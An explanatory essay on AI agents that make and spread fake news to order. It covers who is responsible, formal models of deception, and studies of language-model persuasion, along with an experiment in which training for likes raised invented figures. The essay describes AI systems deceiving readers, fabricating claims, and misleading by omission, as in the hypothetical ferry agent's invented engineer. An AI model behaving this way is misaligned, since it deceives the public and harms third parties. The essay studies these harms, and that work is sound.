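# AI agents that make and spread fake news to order, and who answers for them

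## What is an AI agent that makes fake news to order?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on websites, accounts or files by itself. Most agents today run on a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A person who wants to influence public opinion can give an agent a message to push, or a number of followers to win, and leave it to work out what people will believe, write the articles and publish them. Some of those articles may be fake news, meaning false or misleading claims that someone deliberately presents as news. The subject concerns philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers because it is often unclear who should answer for a harmful story that a program invents.

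In a hypothetical case, a ferry company is competing with one rival to renew its licence to run boats between a port city and an island. The owner pays a small marketing firm to build a local audience of 100,000 and damage the rival's reputation, and the firm gives both goals to an AI agent. The agent opens a page that looks like a local newspaper, posts tide tables and storm warnings, and records which posts people share. Stories about breakdowns are shared most, so it publishes an interview with a fictional ship's engineer who describes how the rival ignored a fire alarm. A week later it correctly reports that the rival cancelled 41 sailings in January, but leaves out that storms closed the harbour and that the client's own boats cancelled 44. By spring the page has 100,000 followers. The owner has seen a weekly chart of the numbers, and nobody at the marketing firm has read either article.

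### Lies, omissions and fake news

The fire-alarm interview looks like a plain lie. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement you believe is false to another person, intending them to believe it is true. The other person can be a whole readership, so anyone who publishes a report they believe is false lies to its readers.

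The article about cancelled sailings contains no false sentence, so it is not a lie on the traditional definition, which excludes leaving something unsaid (some philosophers do count deliberate silence as lying). It is still deception, a broader category that means acting with the aim that someone comes to believe what the deceiver takes to be false. In *Deception*, Sarkadi (2018) gives the example of someone who hates tea but drinks it every day in front of a friend, who reasonably concludes that they like it. The account in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* is closer to the ferry article, since it counts as deception the deliberate holding back of information from a person who then draws a false conclusion. This is withholding, which means deceiving by leaving out a fact that would have changed the audience's conclusion. The fact must be one that would have changed the conclusion because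 every news story leaves out nearly everything.

Definitions of deception differ on whether it has to succeed. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, defines deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, so an article that nobody believes would deceive nobody. Sarkadi requires only an action that the deceiver intends to have that effect. Sarkadi's definition is easier to apply to an influence operation, an organised effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it, because outsiders seldom learn what readers ended up believing. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, still treats it as an open question whether such campaigns influence public opinion at all.

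Scholars also disagree about how much the term "fake news" should cover. Allcott and Gentzkow (2017), in *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, reserve it for articles that are intentionally and verifiably false, and exclude slanted or misleading reports that aren't outright false. On their definition the ferry interview is fake news and the cancellation story isn't. Gelfert (2018), in *Fake News*, includes misleading claims if they are misleading "by design", meaning that the sources and channels themselves exploit readers' biases, for instance by copying the look of a real newspaper. The narrow definition suited Allcott and Gentzkow because they needed a list of stories that fact-checkers had already rejected. The wider one seems better for agents, because a program that scores points for damaging a rival scores the same for a true sentence as for a false one that does equal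 damage.

A harder problem is that the traditional definition of lying requires a person with beliefs and intentions. The ferry owner never saw the interview, and the marketing firm never read it. The agent wrote it, and whether a program has beliefs is disputed. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of systems that have learned to mislead people, avoids the dispute by defining deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. Under this definition, a program can deceive without literally having beliefs or goals. The definition fits an agent that keeps inventing witnesses because they draw readers, though perhaps not an agent that does so once. But it describes only a pattern of behaviour, while people who ask who is to blame usually want to know what somebody intended.

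The target of 100,000 followers is a popularity goal, meaning an instruction or training signal that rewards an agent for attention such as views, likes, followers or votes. It neither rewards nor penalizes truth. The order to damage the rival is a separate goal, and an operation can have either without the other.

### Client, operator, developer, platform

Before social media, a publisher answered for what appeared in its newspaper. Hagiu and Bortoș (2022), in *The Imperative of Responsibility in the Era of Fake News*, describe a modern chain of sources, messages, channels and audience, and they place some responsibility on readers who pass a story on without thinking. When an AI agent makes fake news to order, the "source" splits into three parties who may never meet.

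The client orders the operation, pays for it and sets its aim, but may know very little about it beyond that aim. The operator, here the marketing firm, chooses the model, supplies the accounts, writes the instructions and runs the agent. It therefore knows how the operation works, but may not know what the agent has published on any given day. One person can be both client and operator.

The developer made the underlying model and has probably never heard of the island. How much it can find out depends on where the model runs. If customers use the model on the developer's own servers, the developer receives their requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes influence operations among the misuse of its model Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's summary of OpenAI's findings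 (2026), a Russian group involved with a sham research centre in Latin America had used OpenAI's ChatGPT to generate internal reports about salaries, hiring and firing. From these, OpenAI's investigators inferred that the Russians probably controlled the centre instead of merely working with it. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download it, alter it and run it on their own machines, and its developer sees none of this and cannot switch the model off.

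The platform is the site where the material appears and spreads. Its operator sees accounts, posting times and audience figures, and can remove a page overnight, but doesn't see the client's order. The operator also has mixed motives, because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures on which its revenue depends (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*).

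People can also work for an operation without knowing about it. According to OpenAI's evidence, the local staff of the Latin American centre did not know they were working for a Russian group.

### How much the program does by itself

A person can use a model as a writing tool, supervise an automated pipeline that writes and posts in bulk, or let an agent choose the topics, texts and timing itself. People often call all three "AI-generated disinformation", but the differences between them matter a good deal for blame.

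| | Writing tool | Supervised pipeline | Self-directing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the topic? | A person | A person, for a whole batch | The agent |
| Who writes the text? | The model drafts, a person edits | The model | The agent |
| Who picks the moment to publish? | A person | A schedule that a person set | The agent |
| What has a person read? | Every article | Perhaps a sample | Perhaps nothing |

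In much of the documented use of AI in influence work, people still decide what to publish. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (2026) describes people who used its model to support fake journalists and a front think tank. DiResta reports that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to produce articles. In such cases someone chose the claim and knew its purpose, so the traditional definition of lying easily applies.

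Self-directing agents are newer. In a September 2026 report on Iranian and Chinese "bot armies", the Israeli news site Ynet cited Maor Sellek, a co-founder of the Tel Aviv company IntelEye. Sellek said that agents had run about 1,000 social media accounts, some commenting for the Israeli prime minister and some against, and that the model had picked the topics and texts with no direct human involvement. He called this a defensive research experiment and denied that the company runs influence campaigns.

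Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, describe a finer scale with four levels. The first is people using AI to produce content, and the second is networks of invented personas that people still direct. The third is groups of agents that change their messages and targets in response to what audiences do. The fourth, which they treat as speculative, is groups that also revise their own intermediate goals. The table's "self-directing agent" category covers the third and fourth levels. The ferry agent would be on the third, since it adjusted its stories but kept the targets the firm gave it. They found no clear evidence, as of October 2026, of fully autonomous swarms (large coordinated groups of such agents) running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations, in which people supply judgement and local knowledge, to be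 the more immediate worry.

### The trade before AI

People were selling invented news long before language models existed. Gelfert cites an 1898 magazine article in which the critic J. B. Montgomery-McGovern complained that news bureaus were supplying big-city papers with made-up sensations. To survive fact-checks, the bureaus paid a respectable local, such as a doctor, dentist or architect, to confirm the story to any reporter who asked. The trade called this person a "stand-for", and the ferry agent's engineer plays the same role without pay.

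The best-known modern case is Veles, a small city in what was then Macedonia, where young people ran more than 100 websites about American politics during the 2016 presidential election. BBC's *The city getting rich from fake news* (2016) describes a 19-year-old it calls Goran. He copied articles, mostly from right-wing American sites, gave them catchier headlines, paid Facebook to show them to Trump supporters and collected advertising money when readers clicked. He said he made about 1,800 euros in a month, in a city where the average salary was 350. "Who cares if they are true or false?" he asked the reporter. Researchers quoted in University of Haifa's *The Recipe for Fake News* (2020) estimated that an average site earned around $1,200, and one of them took a local course on making money from viral content. Its methods worked equally well for political fake news, wonder cures and gossip,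 though it didn't teach political fake news as such.

Allcott and Gentzkow describe such producers as maximising short-run profit from clicks, without investing in accuracy or a long-term reputation. The teenagers behind the Veles sites pursued popularity in this way, and some of the sites ran stories for both candidates. The two economists counted 156 false election stories with 38 million Facebook shares, but estimated that the average American adult saw and remembered about one. Hagiu and Bortoș cite the same paper as explaining how fake stories contributed to Trump's victory, but an estimate of one remembered story is too little to support that claim.

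Governments were involved too. In February 2018 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies* set out the case against the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company usually known as a troll farm. Prosecutors alleged that it employed hundreds of people on an annual budget of millions of dollars, with more than 80 on its American project by July 2016, and that the businessman Yevgeniy Prigozhin funded it through other companies. So the client and the operator were already separate. The staff also allegedly paid Americans, who did not know they were dealing with Russians, to stage rallies.

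The agency's results look weak for the money. In their 2025 paper, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues note that one percent of users saw 70 percent of its 2016 Twitter material, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They take this to illustrate the limits of human labour, which is expensive, slow and leaves little room to experiment, and say AI could lift those limits. That is plausible for cost and speed. But if the posts mostly reached the same few people, an agent would have had to find new readers as well as post more.

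### The 2018 warning

That same year, Sarkadi's two-page conference paper discussed the link between fake news and AI. It opens by noting that people are susceptible to manipulation by technological tools, which "may become autonomous" in the future. Sarkadi then describes two dangers. One is a machine with its own goals that might deceive people into voting for whomever it needs in power. The other is software that writes fake reviews, which researchers had already demonstrated. Sarkadi expected that people who could afford such attacks, or who judged the legal risk to be low, would use them despite the rules.

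The paper is a research plan built around a small formal model of how a deceiver exploits what the target already believes. It reports no experiment. Of the two dangers it describes, the one about customers fits later events better, because in the operations described above, people chose to start the software, whatever it then did by itself.

The remark about legal risk was also shrewd. *The Secret Players Behind Macedonia's Fake News Sites* (July 2018), an investigation by OCCRP, a network of reporters who cover organised crime and corruption, showed that the Veles political sites began with Trajche Arsov, a Macedonian media lawyer, rather than with bored teenagers. He and his brother registered the first one in September 2015, and he later hired American and British writers. Arsov said there was no crime, while Macedonian security officials told the reporters it was unclear whether anyone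 had broken the law.

### Who did it, who is to blame, whom the law can reach

Veles shows why the questions of who did it, who is to blame and who is legally liable have to stay separate. Finding out with evidence who ran or ordered an operation is called attribution. For more than a year and a half, the public answer was local youths, and reporters needed domain records, archived pages and weeks of interviews to improve on it. Blame is a moral question, and a complete list of names would not settle it. Arsov, the hired writers, the imitators and the platforms that sold the advertising all had some part, and people can reasonably disagree about how much blame each deserves. The law may not have held anyone liable. Google cut the Veles sites off from its advertising service, and in April 2018 Facebook removed Arsov's pages, which had more than two million followers. These actions largely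 ended the trade without involving a court.

An agent makes each question harder. In the ferry case, an investigator would have to trace a fake newspaper to a marketing firm and then to the owner, with no writers to interview. Blame is harder to assign because of what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one seems to meet the usual conditions of blame because no person chose or foresaw the act. The owner never asked for an invented engineer, and the firm never approved one. It is doubtful that this excuses either of them, since they ordered damage to a rival and then didn't check how it was done. A court case needs a defendant who can be summoned and allegations that can be proved. The owner, who has an office on the quay, is the easiest party to summon but can truthfully testify to never having seen the article.

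## How could an agent work out what its audience will believe?

The ferry agent could learn from its share counts that stories about breakdowns spread, but not that readers who hear about an ignored fire alarm will decide the rival's boats are dangerous. To plan a story for that effect, an agent needs to predict what people will infer. Some researchers have built programs that store the audience's beliefs explicitly and reason about them. Language models instead learn to predict reactions from large numbers of past examples. The explicit programs are easier to understand because a person can follow every step of their reasoning.

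### Beliefs, desires and intentions

A BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent stores what it treats as true, the outcomes it aims for and the actions it has committed to. A BDI version of the ferry agent might store the belief that the rival cancelled 41 sailings, the desire that the rival lose its licence and the intention to publish a story on Friday. A programmer can open the program and read all three.

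Sarkadi chose belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents because behaviour alone doesn't reveal intent. The tea drinker's friend, for example, sees every cup and still draws the wrong conclusion. Sarkadi therefore thought it a mistake to study deception with systems that only learn patterns from data. Language models fit that description fairly well.

A BDI agent can also have beliefs about somebody else's beliefs, for instance that readers think a crew that ignores alarms will eventually sink a boat. A model of what another party believes, wants and will infer is called a theory of mind. Sarkadi holds that an agent needs one to deceive but not to lie. Sarkadi defines lying as saying that something is true when it is false, which a program can do with no idea who is listening. Deceiving is trying to give a target a particular false belief, which is hard to do on purpose without some notion of what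 the target already thinks. If a speaker with no model of the target leaves it with a false belief, Sarkadi would call the result an accident.

Sarkadi takes the requirement partly from the computer scientist Will Bridewell and the philosopher Alistair Isaac. In *Reasoning About Deceit*, they imagine a used-car salesman who says that the wheels are in great condition. He is lying if the wheels are bad and bullshitting if he has no idea. If the wheels are fine and he wants to keep the buyer from asking about the rest of the car, he is paltering, or deceiving with a misleading truth. The buyer can't tell which by inspecting the wheels, and has to guess what the salesman believes and wants. Bridewell and Isaac also require an "ulterior motive", a goal that the speaker ranks above ordinary norms such as truthfulness. The salesman's motive is to sell the car, and the ferry agent's would be the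 100,000 followers or the damage to the rival.

Bridewell and Isaac count lying as one kind of deceptive speech, so the claim that lying needs no theory of mind comes from Sarkadi. That claim also depends on a definition of lying that doesn't require the liar to intend to be believed. On the traditional definition, a liar does intend this, and so must at least understand that the listener has beliefs. The difference between lying and deceiving then looks like one of degree, since both require expecting the listener to believe the statement, but a deceiver also has to predict what the listener will conclude from it.

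### Sarkadi's model, step by step

Sarkadi's 2018 model has two parties, a deceiver and a target, and runs as follows:

1. The deceiver wants the target to believe q (the rival's ferries are dangerous).
2. The deceiver knows that the target accepts "if p, then q" (if a crew ignores a fire alarm, its ferries are dangerous).
3. The deceiver believes that p is false (no crew ignored an alarm).
4. The deceiver tells the target that p.

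The target already accepts that if p is true, q is true, so once it believes p, it concludes q (modus ponens). The deceiver never has to assert q, which is useful for fake news because readers who infer q themselves have no statement of it to check.

The 2018 sketch leaves open whether the deceiver also thinks q is false. The marketing firm might sincerely believe that the rival's boats are dangerous and still invent the engineer. It would then be deceiving readers about the alarm but, in its own view, not about the boats. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) makes the deceiver disbelieve both claims and turns the sketch into a working program.

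In Sarkadi and colleagues' version, a deceiver called Donald answers questions from an interrogator called Ivan. Before he speaks, Donald adds each possible answer to his model of what Ivan believes and checks whether q would follow. When he finds an answer that works, he estimates his chance of success by multiplying Ivan's trust in him, his own skill at reading that trust and his confidence in his model of Ivan. In their worked example, these are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, which gives about 0.26. A "reckless" Donald lies if the estimate is at least 0.25, while a "cautious" one needs 0.75 and so tells the truth.

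A "sceptical" Ivan accepts an answer only if his trust in Donald is at least 0.75, and otherwise believes the opposite. His trust is 0.4. So when cautious Donald truthfully denies p, sceptical Ivan decides that p is true and infers q, as Donald wanted. When reckless Donald asserts p, the same Ivan disbelieves him and doesn't infer q. Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that sceptics are prone to deceiving themselves. But this result depends on the rule that a distrustful Ivan believes the opposite of what he is told. People who distrust a newspaper often just ignore it, and if Ivan had ignored Donald, he would not have inferred q.

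The program can also deceive with a true statement. If p is true, q is false and Ivan wrongly believes that p implies q, Donald can make him believe q just by reporting p. The ferry agent's cancellation story works this way. The company did cancel 41 sailings in a month, and readers accept that a company that does so is unreliable.

Donald models only what Ivan believes. *People use theory of mind to craft lies exploiting audience desires*, by Berke, Sterling and colleagues, reports that human liars also consider what their audience wants. The young people in Veles who paid to show pro-Trump stories to Trump supporters did this without a formal model.

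Donald and Ivan also exchange single facts, whereas a news article offers a story with sources and answers to likely objections. Sarkadi's later work addresses this with argumentation-based dialogue games, in which two players take turns putting forward arguments and attacking or supporting earlier ones. In a chapter of Castagna, Mosca and colleagues' *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020), Sarkadi compares three models: a car-dealing agent, the Donald and Ivan program, and a storytelling game in which the deceiver tries to get the interrogator to accept a whole story. Both players in the storytelling game build their case from the arguments they think the opponent already knows, including the objections. Of the three models, only the storytelling game represents how a target might detect deception, but it has not been implemented in software and does not account for uncertainty.

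Sarkadi says that all three models leave out the environment, meaning anything the deceiver could arrange around the target rather than say to it. This is a large omission for fake news, because material that makes no argument can still make a page look like a newspaper, as the ferry agent's tide tables and storm warnings do. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* extends the approach from pairs to whole societies of deceivers and investigators. According to the paper, deception drives the emergence of agents with higher levels of theory of mind, which can reason about what others believe about beliefs.

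### The same belief from a forgery and an omission

The rule "if p, then q" is all or nothing, while most readers hold a suspicion to some degree. Suppose the readers of a local page think there is a 10% chance that a nearby chemical plant is unsafe. They also think that a report of a serious incident has a probability of 0.8 if the plant is unsafe and 0.05 if it is safe. Bayes' rule gives their belief after they read such a report:

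(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.125 = 64%

Among 1,000 such plants, 100 would be unsafe, and 80 of those would have an incident report. Of the 900 safe plants, 45 would also have one, so 80 of the 125 plants with a report would be unsafe.

Now suppose that inspectors visit and clear the plant. They clear an unsafe plant with probability 0.1 and a safe one with probability 0.9. Readers who learn about both the incident and the clearance should come down a long way:

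(0.64 × 0.1) / (0.64 × 0.1 + 0.36 × 0.9) = 0.064 / 0.388 ≈ 16.5%

A client wants the public to think the plant is unsafe. If nothing has happened there, the agent can forge an incident report, which raises the probability that readers who take it as real give to the plant being unsafe from 10% to 64%. If an incident did happen and inspectors then cleared the plant, the agent can report the incident accurately and leave out the clearance. Readers again end up at 64%, but would have been at 16.5% if they had known all the facts. An agent that scores articles only by the belief they produce has no reason to prefer either method. A line-by-line fact-check of both articles will find a false sentence only in the forgery.

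The omission can work better or worse than this, depending on what readers believe about the page. Suppose they know that an inspection took place. If they trust the page to report a clearance, its silence suggests that the plant failed, and their belief that it failed rises to 94%. If they know that the page is hostile to the plant and would have announced a failure, the same silence suggests that the plant passed, and their belief should fall to 16.5%. So an agent that withholds facts needs a model of how far its audience trusts it, as Donald does. Real readers don't calculate like this, but the direction of the effect seems right, and it explains why an operation would spend months on tide tables.

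### What language models use instead

An agent built on a language model normally has no list of its readers' beliefs and no stored rule connecting p to q. It relies on learned predictions of how people react, profiles of the audience and feedback about what worked before. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested all of these in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a set position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

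For the learned prediction, the researchers trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to estimate how much a reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest estimate. Donald does the same when he tries each answer, predicts its effect and picks the best. But the reward model produces only a score, and nobody can look inside it to see what the person believes or why the reply should work.

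The profiles contained the person's starting opinion, a written explanation of it and, in some versions, nine further details such as age and party. For feedback, the researchers trained some models further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. A page like the ferry agent's would get cruder feedback, mostly clicks and shares. Training a model on audience approval also creates other problems.

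The reward model made open-weight models 2.32 percentage points more persuasive on average. It raised the persuasive effect of a small model that could run on a laptop from about 6 percentage points to about 9, matching the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. An operator with a small budget could therefore run a persuasive chatbot on its own machines. It would still need a reward model, and the one in these trials was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained through OpenAI's service.

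### Is this theory of mind?

In *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that language models can't form or use a theory of mind and so can't deceive in the full sense. They call what the models do "banal" deception, meaning that people come to believe false things because of their own mental shortcuts and the setting in which they meet the text. Their evidence is a survey of 220 ChatGPT users and 12 interviews about how people perceive misleading answers. This can't show what a model is able to represent, so their claim about theory of mind rests on an argument from how language models are built.

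Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. Their game has three policy proposals and nine facts about what the proposals would do. The persuader knows all nine facts, and the target is missing four. The target switches to the persuader's favourite proposal if it learns two particular facts, but prefers another if it learns them all. To win, the persuader has to disclose some facts and withhold others, much as the ferry agent did with the cancellations. The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in some games, and had to ask in others.

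The persuaders were people and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They faced a bot that responded only to relevant facts, then people with assigned values, then people with their own values. The table gives the share of games each persuader won.

| Target | o3, had to ask | People, had to ask | o3, could see | People, could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
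| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 did no better than chance when it had to ask. Against people it did at least as well as human persuaders, although its leads in the games where it had to ask were too small to rule out luck. With role-playing targets, it asked fewer than one question per game and disclosed more than twice as many facts as the human persuaders did. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade without planning around the other person's mind. They suggest that it uses learned associations instead of a causal model of how beliefs lead to choices, though they accept that poor multi-step planning or the bot's unhelpful manner could also explain its failure against the bot. Some of the groups were tiny, and the 94% comes from 18 games.

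*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) found more ability to work out what people will believe. It gave six models a simulated building and a list of beliefs that its occupants should end up with, some true and some false. The models couldn't argue with anyone, so they had to move people and objects between rooms so that each person saw the right things and missed others. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only model to beat the 40 human participants. All the models, like the people, did worse when the belief had to be false. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. But creating a false belief takes the extra work of keeping somebody from seeing something, so the gap is weak evidence of whether a model would be reluctant to deceive.

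The two results conflict less than they appear to. Slater's characters only watch, so a model can deduce what each one believes from the list of events. In Moore's hidden games, the persuader had to ask questions to discover beliefs, and o3 is also the older model. The results suggest that current models can plan around beliefs that are clear from the information they are given, but that o3, at least, was poor at discovering hidden ones. This weakness probably matters less to a publisher than to a negotiator, since a newspaper seldom questions its readers one by one. None of these tests was designed to show whether a program that plans this way also intends to deceive.

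### What makes AI persuasive, and what it costs in accuracy

The conditions in the 2025 trials moved opinions by 9.4 points on average. The table shows how much Hackenburg and colleagues increased that effect by changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of one 200-word message from it | 2.94 |
| A reward model that picks the replies (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
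| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 |
| Extra training on successful conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |

The top row suggests that fake newspapers are at a disadvantage, because an article is a fixed message. The figures imply that GPT-4o's message alone still moved people by about 7 points, which is a lot, but the participants were paid and had the text put in front of them.

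The more persuasive versions made more checkable claims, and each extra claim went with a gain of about 0.3 points. The claims also became less accurate as their number grew. Of the 466,769 claims the researchers checked, 81% were accurate on the whole. But when told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% accurate to 62%, and GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56% in one of the experiments. The researchers estimated that a system with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

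Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the falsehoods were what persuaded people by explicitly telling one model to use fabricated information. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the inaccuracy looks like a by-product of producing claims in bulk. This fits the plant example, where a true report and a forged one move readers equally.

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against much stronger human opponents. It covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters included four world champions and had chosen the issues themselves. In a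 test with real money, AI raised over three times as much for Save the Children as canvassers did, measured against a control group.

The advantage came largely from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and tied with debaters who had practised against it. Across conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they felt that their partner had "lied or made things up".

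Five to ten months later, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants again. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The drop is a problem for a client who wants one article to change minds for good, but less of a problem for a client who publishes daily or has a licence decision next week.

An agent that persuades people in one place may not persuade people in another. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with the company's Gemini 3 Pro, while a control group read information cards. The results differed by subject and by country. How often the model used manipulative techniques didn't reliably predict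 whether it changed people's minds, so an operator couldn't count on more manipulation to persuade more people.

### How much personal details add

Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that tailoring a message to each person, which is how many people expect AI propaganda to work, added 0.43 points to its persuasive effect. That is less than a twentieth of the average effect, and none of their methods of personalisation gained more than one point in any experiment.

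Other trials have found that tailoring messages does make them more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 out-argued human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) contrasts this result with large studies that found little gain from personalisation over a strong generic prompt. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive than untailored ones. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the findings may differ because researchers define personalisation differently, using anything from age and party to personality and moral outlook. Richer psychological information might improve persuasion in cases where demographic information doesn't.

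The kind of decision may also matter. When o3 could see what its targets knew and valued, it won far more games against people with their own values, although that difference weakened when Moore and colleagues relaxed their rules for excluding games. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI adviser already got 35.0% of people to reconsider a decision without information about their personal context, and 59.2% with it. People whose context the adviser had said they felt more influenced by it, but they didn't trust or like it any less.

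For a page with 100,000 readers, the evidence favours publishing many plausible claims on a subject people already care about. An agent doing this would probably gain little from knowing each reader's age and party. Personal details might help more in private messages to a few people whose situation the agent knew well, such as the members of the board that awards the ferry licence.

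## Does a popularity goal lead an agent to make things up?

A popularity goal leads some models, but not all, to make things up more often. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two language models to write social media posts that readers would like. One model then invented figures almost three times as often as before, and the other invented them less often.

### Training a model for likes

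The two models were Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta. Both are open-weight and have about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. El and Zou used 2,048 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, half for training and half for testing. They told the models to write a post that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".

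The model wrote two posts for each training article. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 readers based on film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each simulated reader wrote its thoughts on both posts and picked the one it would like.

The models learned from these choices in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning throws away the losing post and adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write the winner. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what all 20 characters wrote, because a like shows only which post won, while a comment may show which sentence won it. Text feedback minimises

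−log P(winning post | article) − Σ log P(reader's thoughts | article, both posts)

where P is the probability that the model gives to a text, and the sum covers the 20 readers. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term. Neither term depends on whether the post is true. The readers couldn't enforce accuracy either, since they saw the two posts but not the article.

El and Zou then matched each trained model against its untrained version on the test articles. Qwen trained with text feedback won 57.5% of the readers' choices. To measure disinformation, they had GPT-4o check every post for numbers or other quantitative claims that weren't in the article. It flagged 1.66% of Qwen's posts before training and 4.79% after. They report this in the abstract as a 188.6% rise, but in a set of 1,024 posts it is an increase from about 17 flagged posts to about 49.

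One of the articles reported that a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta had killed at least 78 people and injured 180. The untrained model's post gave no numbers. The model trained with rejection fine-tuning gave the correct numbers, and the model trained with text feedback raised the death toll to 80.

Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, or from about 80 posts to 57, although it won more likes than before. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in the city or the country. The table gives the share of posts with a figure that wasn't in the article.

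| Model and readers | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, film characters | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama, film characters | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, demographic profiles | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% |
| Llama, demographic profiles | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% |

All eight trained versions got more likes than the model they started from, by 2.4 to 7.5 points. Only three of the eight invented more figures, so a model can become more popular without inventing more figures.

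The table also gives a rough idea of how much these percentages vary by chance. An untrained model's posts can't depend on who will read them later, yet Qwen started at 1.66% in one version of the experiment and 2.70% in the other, and Llama started at 7.78% and 5.86%. Llama's fall from 7.78% to 5.53% is barely larger than the gap between its two starting points, so it may be noise. Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% is about three times its gap, and its percentage also rose with the other set of readers, so the increase is probably real.

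Training changed the tone of the models' writing more consistently. When the models wrote campaign speeches for American congressional candidates, the share of speeches with charged populist language, such as "the system is broken", rose in all eight comparisons. With film characters as voters, Qwen's share rose from 26.7% to about 30%. In a third task, the models' sales pitches were also misleading more often in all eight comparisons, though from a low base. Qwen's share of misleading pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43% after rejection fine-tuning. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description gave no material.

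### How much the experiment can show about fake news

The disinformation measure only covers numbers, so it would miss the ferry agent's interview with a fictional engineer if the engineer mentioned no figures. It could also flag a true post. For example, one article in the set reported that the French Open had been at Roland Garros since 1928, and a post might say "more than 80 years" instead. People checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 20 posts and agreed with 18, which is reassuring, but 20 posts is a small sample for a measure that flags only a few in every hundred.

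Real readers could also behave differently from Dorothy. El and Zou acknowledge that readers can draw on outside knowledge and punish made-up claims, which might weaken the effect. But participants in the persuasion trials hardly noticed false claims, so this correction is probably weak on subjects that readers can't check themselves.

The only test with people used sales pitches. Thirty-eight participants compared pairs of pitches for 49 products, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, and chose the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The statistical test treats these choices as independent, although each participant made about 25 of them. The gain was close to the 5.9 points in the simulation, so the simulated shoppers predicted real preferences fairly well. But the result is little evidence of whether people prefer falsehoods.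 GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the trained Llama's pitches as misleading, or about one in a set of 49, so the participants must have preferred the trained pitches mostly for other reasons.

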